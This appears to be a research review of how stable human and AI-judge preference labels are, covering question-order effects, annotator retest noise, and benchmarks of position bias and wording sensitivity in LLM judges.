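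*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) discusses a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half of them heard the Clinton question first. When the Clinton question came first, 50 per cent said yes to it, compared with 57 per cent when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68 and 60 per cent. Gore therefore led Clinton by 18 points in answers to the first question, and by 3 points in answers to the second.

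Wang and Busemeyer explain such effects with the mathematics that physicists use for measurements whose order matters. They represent a person's belief as an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow along that direction. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, so the person comes to the next question with a slightly different belief.

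The model makes an exact prediction, which they call the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, it is

P(A yes, then B yes) + P(A no, then B no) = P(B yes, then A yes) + P(B no, then A no)

So the order can change how many people say yes to both questions and how many say no to both, but not the total who give matching answers. To see why, let A and B also stand for projecting the arrow onto each "yes" direction. The combined operation for matching answers is 1 − A − B + AB + BA, which stays the same when A and B change places.

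The Clinton and Gore answers fit this closely. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, 49 per cent said yes twice in one order and 56 per cent in the other. The shares saying no twice were 28 and 21 per cent, according to *Quantum Theory Predicts Answers in Surveys* (2014), a summary by the Michigan public defenders' office SADO. In both orders, 77 per cent gave the same answer to both questions.

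In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, four from Gallup and 66 from the Pew Research Center, and on two experiments of their own. Each survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. The news service Inside Science reported that the equality held every time the two questions were asked one immediately after the other. It failed in a survey with a third question in between, as the model predicts.

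A tester could use the equality if Ruth judges the two headache answers one at a time, for example by saying whether each is safe enough to send. It doesn't apply directly when she sees both answers side by side and the tester swaps their positions. Satisfying the equality also doesn't show that people have settled views, since the answers about Clinton and Gore satisfied it even though they changed by seven or eight points.

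Researchers still disagree about how well quantum models fit people's answers to a repeated question. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the standard version can't account for both order effects and people's tendency to repeat earlier answers. Busemeyer and Wang (2017) replied in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* with an experiment on 325 people. They asked a question, then a related one, then the original again. They report that answers to the original became less certain, as the theory predicts. If so, retest noise depends partly on what annotators judge between the test and the retest.

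### The person asking

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals had no bearing on economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. So they had economists run the study, and they also offered incentives and controlled for order. Slovic reports that reversals remained common. Reversals evidently can persist when different people ask the questions, though a change in the experimenters' profession is a fairly small one.

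Pressure from the experimenter had a clearer effect in the roulette experiment. After the students had answered, an experimenter told 11 of the 14 that their answers were inconsistent and urged them to reconsider. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing how the inconsistency could cost them money, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic had no comparison group with a neutral interviewer, so it is hard to know how many would have changed their answers without being urged to.

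In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, Lichtenstein pressed a student who preferred the safe bet but had priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She walked him through a trade in which he bought the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and sold that back for 401. This left him with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trade. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent. He could have fixed them by cutting his price for the long shot to 399, but he said he would be doing it "just to make myself look rational", because he didn't think 399 was what the bet was worth to him.

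Survey researchers usually measure an interviewer's effect as ρ, the share of the variation in answers that lies between interviewers. If each interviewer questions m people, the variance of the survey's average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so even a small share can matter when m is large. For example, the variance doubles when ρ is 1 per cent and each interviewer questions 101 people. Estimating ρ requires at least two interviewers. If one chatbot questions every annotator, its effect is the same throughout the data and this method can't reveal it.

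### Preferences that settle with practice

Some economists accept these findings but still believe that people have stable preferences. In their view, which Plott later called the discovered preference hypothesis, people need experience to find out what they prefer, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are mistakes that practice should correct.

The best evidence for this in Slovic's review comes from Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994), who eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and paid harsh penalties for being inconsistent. Reversals had persisted under less demanding conditions, including higher stakes, cash laid out on the desk, and an experimental market where people could trade their bets.

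The market results show that practice can make people consistent. They are weaker evidence that practice reveals what people already wanted, because someone who loses money on every mismatch has good reason to make the answers match any way they can. The student in the transcript saw how to make his answers match without changing his mind about either bet. Weber and Johnson also cite research in which arbitrary starting numbers kept affecting people's prices despite experience and market feedback.

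Annotation offers few of the conditions that worked. Ruth gets plenty of repetition, but she is unlikely to learn whether the user saw a doctor or what the doctor found. If the developer corrects her, it will probably be for disagreeing with her colleagues or an answer key. She may become more consistent, but only by learning to predict what the developer wants.

### Which preferences should pass

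Annotators should pass the checks when they have already made up their minds, or when nearly all their considerations point the same way. They should also do fairly well on subjects they care about, judging by Converse's survey respondents, and on judgments they have practised with real feedback.

We should expect many honest preferences to fail a framing invariance test, especially those that require a trade-off Ruth has never had to make, such as how much reassurance is worth how much caution. Comparing two good answers often requires such a trade-off, because neither is better in every respect. Asking annotators how sure they are may not identify these cases, since the students who reversed their preferences felt as strongly as those who didn't.

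Someone could defend the premise by saying that a preference that changes with the wording was never genuine. That would make the premise true by definition, but it wouldn't help detect AI influence, because a failed check would then show only that Ruth had no settled preference. That could easily have been the case before she used the assistant.

The premise that sincere preferences stay the same when a question is reframed is more plausible if it covers only settled preferences. A failed check then means the judgment was probably unsettled, and influence is one of several possible reasons. An excess flip rate is only weak evidence for any one of them, because people with mixed feelings can produce one without AI influence.

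## How stable human labels are in preference datasets

Judging a chatbot's answer might be easier than pricing a gamble or choosing a highway programme, so annotators could be more consistent than the people in those experiments. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two public datasets of human ratings. Other researchers have asked people to repeat their judgments or have tried to change them.

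### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types and suggest how to recognise each one:

- A *non-attitude* is a guess from someone with no view, like those Converse described. It tends to change when the same item comes back later.
- A *constructed preference* tends to change with the wording.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a misunderstood scale. The signs include sensitivity to order and high scores for answers that have obviously failed.
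- A *genuine preference* reflects the annotator's values or tastes. It should survive all these changes, though it may waver if the person's view is still forming.

They would discard non-attitudes or give them little weight, use constructed preferences with caution, repair the task when they find artefacts, and train on the rest. They also warn that a consistent annotator may be answering a different question from the one the developer intended. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every check, as will one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

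People with mixed feelings also change their answers on an identical retest, so a tester who used only the retest would probably mistake some of their answers for non-attitudes.

### The same answer rated twice

In the first dataset, PRISM, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the score to the participants.

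Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9 per cent. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores in these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers classified them as follows:

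| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

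Ghafouri and colleagues based these classifications largely on what the annotator was rating, including whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They could think of no preference that would explain the scores for "Hello", so they called them non-attitudes, but the annotator who gave it a 10 may just have been careless with the slider. They classified all 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern is largely a product of how they assigned the categories, although they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

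The 57 per cent is a share of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings, because the researchers classified only pairs rated at least 15 points apart. PRISM's 44 inconsistent pairs would be half of all identical pairs if its annotators rated 88, but 5 per cent if they rated 880. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't provide base rates.

Some of the 44 pairs may not be retests. After the first turn of a conversation, Kirk and colleagues had the chosen model write two answers, which the annotator rated together. If the model wrote the same answer twice, the annotator would have seen both copies at once and might have assumed the ratings were supposed to differ.

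The 19.9 per cent figure has a different problem, which is that about half of the inconsistent pairs compare different answers to one question. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same answer. An annotator may have good reason to score different answers differently. The paper's appendix gives a much higher rate at the same similarity cut-off, 55 per cent (24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933). Many of those pairs may also compare different answers, since PRISM's annotators rated up to four models' answers to each opening message. Neither figure measures how often people change their minds about the same answer.

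### Two wordings of one request

The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings to find similar prompts. Seven pairs of prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. These gave 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240 (35.7 per cent) differed by 15 points or more.

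The researchers themselves say that four of the seven pairs should get different ratings. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it keeps. People rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, as the researchers expected, but the 35.7 per cent includes every difference of 15 points or more, even expected ones. Li and colleagues built the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and keeping up to two of them. A search for similar prompts could therefore easily find two versions that were meant to differ in harm.

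The other three pairs are closer to a framing test. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two members of each pair as equivalent. They report that 16.7 per cent of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5 per cent by 16 to 30.

| Requests | Average harm ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' degrees; its chief executive's education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
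| Reverse-engineering an app, as a security researcher; as a student of penetration testing | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's boron controls and ignoring alarms; manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. The researchers regard the two as the same dangerous request in different technical language. But the second also describes its aim as maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor.

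A single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and none of the three clearly passes the test of mutual entailment. The Goldman Sachs questions ask for different facts and are similar mainly because both are harmless. In the app pair, only the first request includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses. Elsewhere in the study, Ghafouri and colleagues expect a stated protective purpose to lower the harm rating.

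The averages suggest that wording had a consistent effect only on the reactor pair. For the app pair, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. Ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings could produce that result even if wording had no effect. PluriHarms has no identical retest, so we can't tell how much of the 16.7 per cent was retest noise.

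The 15-point threshold can't separate the two either. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores. If those changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 per cent will exceed one standard deviation, however steady people are. When the researchers used a wider set of PluriHarms pairs and raised the threshold to two of each annotator's own standard deviations, the rate was 14.7 per cent.

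### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

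A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also come from careful judgment. Suppose Ruth reads five privacy prompts, ranging from harmless to alarming, and rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Her ratio could easily be near 1. A colleague who gives 80 to anything that mentions privacy would have a ratio of zero and look consistent. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious requests, so careful judgment could often produce a ratio near 1.

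The annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest did. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive, but the difference might instead arise because some people rate whole topics as dangerous.

The 18.6 per cent figure seems to be a mistake. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from everyone. The verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore changed 11.3 per cent of verdicts. The headline figure probably came from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would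 have flipped if they had removed a random half.

### Inattention, noise models and cost

A sceptic could attribute most of these inconsistencies to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on the content and persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. This is a fair answer to the claim that a few careless people cause the problem, but it doesn't rule out occasional lapses by careful people. Of the 44 PRISM pairs, 26 involved small talk or factual questions, where a lapse is at least as plausible as a missing preference.

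Others might accept the instability but expect better statistics to absorb it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that an annotator first forms a true preference and that something then flips the recorded label with probability ε, which varies from item to item. If p is the probability of the label without any flipping, the probability of seeing it in the data is

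(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

For the headache comparison, a true probability of 0.73 and a flip probability ε of 0.1 would give an observed probability of 0.68. If ε is 0.5, the label contains no information and training ignores it. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's scores for them.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that models of this kind treat different problems as different amounts of noise. A non-attitude has no true preference to recover, while a constructed preference may be informative as long as the framing stays fixed. The objection applies well to this example, because none of the features that Xu and colleagues use would change if the developer reworded the instruction, swapped the answers or named a different asker.

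The remaining objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting by repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone answering at random but not to measure a flip rate precisely. With 20 repeats and a true flip rate of 15 per cent, the standard error is 8 percentage points.

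### Changing stated preferences on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how annotators judge without changing what they value. Annotators learned the rules of a simple delivery game in which a van loses points for moving, gains them for collecting coins, and gains many more for reaching its destination. The annotators then compared pairs of short routes. A route can be judged by the points the van has scored so far or by the quality of its decisions. The two can differ because a van that has passed up a coin to head for its destination may be in a better position.

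The researchers pushed different groups towards each standard and counted how often people's choices matched it. Each cell shows the figure for the control group, then the figure for the group they tried to influence.

| Intervention | Points so far | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant score beside each route | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use the standard | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
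| Training them, then switching to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control question in the last experiment was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices about 10 points towards the first standard. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way.

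Training could make people apply a standard they didn't fully accept. People trained to judge by points so far followed that rule about three-quarters of the time, but when asked how often they agreed with it, they averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

These results show that a developer can change the labels substantially through training or the choice of question, even when everyone has learned the same point values. They don't show a failure of framing invariance, because "better immediate outcomes" is a narrower criterion than "prefer". The size of the effect is uncertain. Apart from the experiment that displayed scores, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their hundreds of judgments as independent.

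### Retests, order and the interface

The largest of these retests, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in each of three to five sessions. The analysis covered 404 people who had passed every attention check. On average, people's answers differed from their own usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison.

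The flip rate between two sittings is higher than this, because either answer could be the unusual one. If the answers are independent, 6 per cent corresponds to a flip rate of about 11 per cent (2 × 0.06 × 0.94), and 20 per cent to about 32 per cent. People changed their answers least when seven of the patients' eight characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more when the advantages were evenly divided. This is evidence that instability among attentive people comes partly from difficult trade-offs, and it is better evidence than PRISM's greetings.

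Chatbot comparisons seem to follow the same pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. The paper reports low consistency for answers first rated "slightly better" and higher consistency for those rated "much better". The researchers tested their models only on the second group. A developer who records which answer was preferred, but not by how much, loses information about which labels may flip.

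Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again in the reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. However, one point is a quarter of the scale's range, and people were rating similarity rather than preference.

The effect of order is harder to measure for preferences. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics each time, so their figures combine any order effect with retest noise. Measuring the excess flip rate for order would require a second set of repeats in the original order.

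Lambert says that the effects of subtle interface changes are also not well studied. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgments because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Annotators' moods may also affect their labels, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), but the size of any effect is unknown.

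Average preferences can be stable even when individuals' preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and found that the two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. This suggests that random noise had little effect on the overall preferences. But if the instructions had pushed everyone in the same direction, both halves would share that bias and still agree.

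### How much instability to expect

The kidney study provides the best starting estimate, a flip rate of roughly one in ten for clear comparisons and up to one in three for difficult ones. Preference data contains many difficult comparisons, so a test that flagged every annotator with a flip rate above 10 per cent as suspicious would include many people whom no AI had influenced.

These rates may not apply to chatbot answers, so a developer would need to measure retest noise on the actual task. The excess flip rates for wording and order are even less certain, since none of these studies compares a changed version with an identical retest in the same people. PRISM cannot provide a baseline free of AI influence either, because its annotators were talking to the models they rated, and 84 per cent of them had already used language models, directly or through other products.

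## How consistent AI judges are and whether consistency means accuracy

AI judges are much easier to test than people. A tester can repeat a comparison as often as necessary, and the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, estimate that one run of their test, which takes 19,500 judgments, costs less than $7 and finishes within an hour, while human experts would need about 100 days and $82,000. Researchers have therefore measured things for AI judges that the studies of annotators left out, including how much a change of wording adds to retest noise.

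### Swapping the answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues call their test SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. Write y(i, j) = 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first and j second, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 if it calls a tie. A consistent judge gives y(i, j) = −y(j, i), because the order shouldn't affect which answer wins. Pair instability is the share of pairs that break this rule:

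pair instability = (number of pairs with y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) / (number of pairs)

SAGE also measures how far the judgments are from forming a ranking. If p(i, j) is the verdict that a particular ranking implies, then

ranking violation = minimum over all rankings of (number of judgments with y(i, j) ≠ p(i, j))

This is the smallest number of judgments that would have to change before they all fitted one ranking, with ties allowed.

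Suppose an AI judge replaces Ruth and compares three answers to the headache question: the cautious one, the direct one, and a warm one that mostly offers reassurance. It prefers cautious to direct and direct to warm in both orders, but between cautious and warm it picks whichever comes first. One of the three pairs is unstable, so the pair instability is 0.33. The ranking cautious, direct, warm contradicts one of the six judgments, so the ranking violation is 1.

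Suppose another judge prefers cautious to direct, direct to warm, and warm to cautious, whichever answer comes first. Its pair instability is zero, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Both judgments of one pair would have to change to make a ranking possible, so the ranking violation is 2. A tester who only swapped the order of the answers would miss this problem.

SAGE's easy items use answers from six models of very different ability. On the hard items, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are closer in quality. These are the results for eight of the 13 judges:

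| Judge (year of release) | Pair instability, easy | Pair instability, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat (2025) | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 27.9% | 46.4% |

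The paper's abstract says both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results show a much higher rate for GPT-5-Chat.

Ranking violation adds little to these results, because every unstable pair already forces at least one judgment to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.75 unstable pairs per hard question (25 per cent of the 15 pairs) and a ranking violation of 4.08. Circular preferences like those of the second judge in the headache example therefore seem fairly rare.

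Feng, Wang and colleagues also gave a sample of 50 questions to 20 graduate students. The students' pair instability was 14.5 per cent on easy items and 33.2 per cent on hard ones. The two orders of each pair went to different students, so we can't conclude from these figures that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more consistent than a person. If two students disagreed about the answers, the pair would count as unstable even if the order affected neither of them.

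SAGE does not retest AI judges on identical prompts, so its pair instability figures combine the effect of order with retest noise. Some judges clearly favour a position, though. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B (2024) was inconsistent 76 per cent of the time. A judge choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would be inconsistent only 67 per cent of the time, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain Llama's rate.

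Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini (2025) to judge 29 comparisons 50 times each, shuffling the order of the answers. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that comparison. The median rates were lower, at 4 and 6 per cent for the two judges, but the rate exceeded 20 per cent on eight of the 29 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

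This preference for a position is called position bias. A larger study by Shi and colleagues, cited in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), covered 12 judges and more than 100,000 judgments. It found that position bias is a stable trait that differs between models and has the most effect when the two answers are close in quality.

Part of the instability may come from judges applying different standards to different pairs. Pair instability fell by only 16 per cent when Feng, Wang and colleagues had a judge write down its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair.

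### Asking the opposite question

A judge that calls a text toxic should deny that it is non-toxic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 AI judges for this kind of consistency by asking them each question and its negation. The questions were whether an answer was true, a text was toxic, a sentence was grammatical, or a chatbot's response would help someone achieve a prohibited goal. The researchers counted a pair of answers as inconsistent when the two contradicted each other.

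The most consistent judges were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 (both 2025), which contradicted themselves on 5.7 and 5.8 per cent of items, averaged over the four tasks. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B (both 2024) did so on 7.6 and 7.9 per cent. The least consistent was the very small Llama 3.2 1B (2024), at 66.3 per cent. Answering at random would give 50 per cent. A judge can do worse than that if it favours the same word whatever the question, because a judge that always said yes would contradict itself on every item.

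In one example, a user asked for an email that would trick people into giving up their passwords. The judge returned "yes" both when asked whether the response gave practical help with this and when asked whether it avoided giving such help. Its explanation for the first answer was that the email would mislead users into changing their credentials, and for the second, that the email only suggested changing passwords. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a developer who read only one would have little reason to doubt the verdict.

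Llama models tended to answer yes and OpenAI's models tended to answer no. Rewording the question can miss a bias like this, which only negating the question would reveal. For example, a judge that answers no too readily to "Is this response harmful?" may also answer no to "Does this response cause harm?", and so pass the check while labelling too many responses safe.

Hwang and colleagues call this framing bias, but a contradiction may instead come from something simpler, such as a small model misreading "non-toxic". Consistency could also vary sharply between tasks. Qwen 2.5 14B (2024) gave contradictory answers on 71 per cent of toxicity items and 4 per cent of grammar items. The researchers set the randomness of the models' output to zero where they could, but they don't report running the same prompts twice, so some of the lower figures may be partly noise.

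### Rewording the instruction

JudgeSense, an 880-item benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures the effect of rewording separately from retest noise. Each judge gets each item in two wordings, plus an identical repeat. One pair of wordings is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The excess flip rate is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings.

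They tested 25 judges and left out results where a judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90 per cent of identical repeats. The average excess flip rates were:

| Task | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Saying whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

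The figure for coherence is high partly because five possible ratings offer more ways to disagree than two possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the figure fell to 7.4 points.

Choosing the better of two responses is the task most like the one that produces preference data. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, the researchers could not establish that the effect on this task was larger than 2 points, the threshold they had set for practical importance. Two of the newest judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 (both 2026), were particularly steady, with excess flip rates of 1.9 and 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) had an excess of 18 points on coherence, close to the average, but the researchers ran out of funds before it finished the comparison task. They tested no OpenAI models.

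A low excess flip rate can also be misleading. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time it saw the same instruction, but changed 33 per cent of its ratings when the wording changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) changed 38 per cent when the wording changed and 33 per cent when the instruction stayed the same. Its excess flip rate, the difference between the two, is only 5 points, although its ratings were less reliable than Llama's under both conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude such cases because when ratings already vary under the same instruction, there is less agreement for rewording to reduce.

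Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found larger effects using five wordings of each instruction. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judgments agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B (both 2024), gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-VL-30B (both 2025), and Kimi K2.5 (2026). Kappa averaged 0.89 when the judges received the same instruction again. Across different wordings, it averaged only 0.40 in the detailed results, though the text of the paper gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

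The instructions may not have been fully equivalent. Some of the rewording changed the judge's role or how it had to present its answer. Human raters scored the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 on whether they asked for the same task. Subasic and colleagues also cite a text-embedding similarity of 0.93, but Frias found that instructions with opposite meanings could score even higher. JudgeSense's wordings are simpler, but no independent raters have confirmed that they are equivalent either.

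Rewording could also change which model appeared to be best. Subasic and colleagues had a judge grade four models' answers to reading questions. Changing the wording altered the models' ranking 43 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's place varied from first to third. But on one test of conversation, the ranking was the same under every wording. Rewording might therefore change which model a developer chooses on one task but not another, even when it changes individual scores on both.

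### Changing the story and the procedure

The checks so far changed the instruction or the order of the answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) also changed the material being judged. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both 2025), and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B (both 2024).

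| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| Changing the point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions | 22.5% |
| Giving no instruction and inferring a verdict from the model's advice | 55.0% |

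Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put retest noise at 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the model, and conclude that the trivial edits had little effect beyond it. But their noise figure is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. For the edited posts, they compared a single verdict with the majority of those three runs, which produces fewer disagreements by chance. If a judge gives its less usual verdict on a post one time in 20, three runs will disagree about 14 per cent of the time, while a new run will differ from their majority only about 6 per cent of the time.

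If each post has only two plausible verdicts, the comparable noise is between a third and two-thirds of the published figure, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent instead of the published average of 8.3 per cent across the four models. The trivial edits would then have had a small effect beyond this noise, similar in size to that of rewording on most of JudgeSense's tasks.

The effect of point of view is large by any of these standards, but its cause is less clear. The original posts were already in the first person, but rewriting them as ordinary first-person dilemmas, without the forum's language and with "Am I at fault?" at the end, changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts. Rewriting them in the third person changed 27.3 per cent. So most of the effect appeared even when the narrator stayed the same. It may have come from removing the forum's conventions, or from differences in the instruction that accompanied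 each format.

This experiment is also relevant to the *different asker* check. The asker is the person being judged in the first-person version, and an unnamed person asking about others in the third-person version. But the narration changed too, so we can't tell from the results whether an AI judge would give a hospital and a chatbot company different verdicts on the same two headache answers.

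The persuasive remarks come closer to showing how a judge responds to what the asker seems to want. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally said that nobody was at fault. When the man ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking for a verdict, three of the four blamed him. Across all posts, such self-justification slightly increased the blame. A judge can evidently move away from a hint, so a tester who checked only whether judges side with the asker would miss some of the effect. Other remarks gave the judge new information, such as that the narrator had reacted this way before, so a change of verdict could be reasonable.

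AI judges often violate procedure invariance too. SAGE compared the scores that judges gave to single answers with their choices between pairs. On hard items, the two methods agreed only 41.5 per cent of the time for GPT-5-Chat and 32.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tied scores may explain part of the disagreement, because a judge might score two answers the same but still pick one when it has to compare them. Yagubyan's judges often picked winners between answers whose average scores were almost identical.

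In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this inconsistency inside five open models from 2024 and 2025, the largest with 27 billion parameters. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which components affected the answers and found that ratings and yes-or-no verdicts shared a group of components in the middle and later layers, then relied on separate ones near the output.

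They conclude that the model forms one evaluation and becomes inconsistent when converting it into a particular format. This resembles the view of Mellers and colleagues that people have stable values but combine them differently depending on the question. If this conclusion is right, failing a check across formats is weak evidence that a judge has no settled evaluation. The finding may not extend to larger models, or to changes of wording and order within one format.

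### Accuracy across judges

Consistent judges tend to be more accurate. Feng, Wang and colleagues ranked their 13 models by pair instability and by errors on two benchmarks with answer keys. The rank correlation was 0.80 for LLMBar, whose wrong answers are meant to look appealing, and 0.89 for RewardBench 2. The results for ranking violation were nearly the same.

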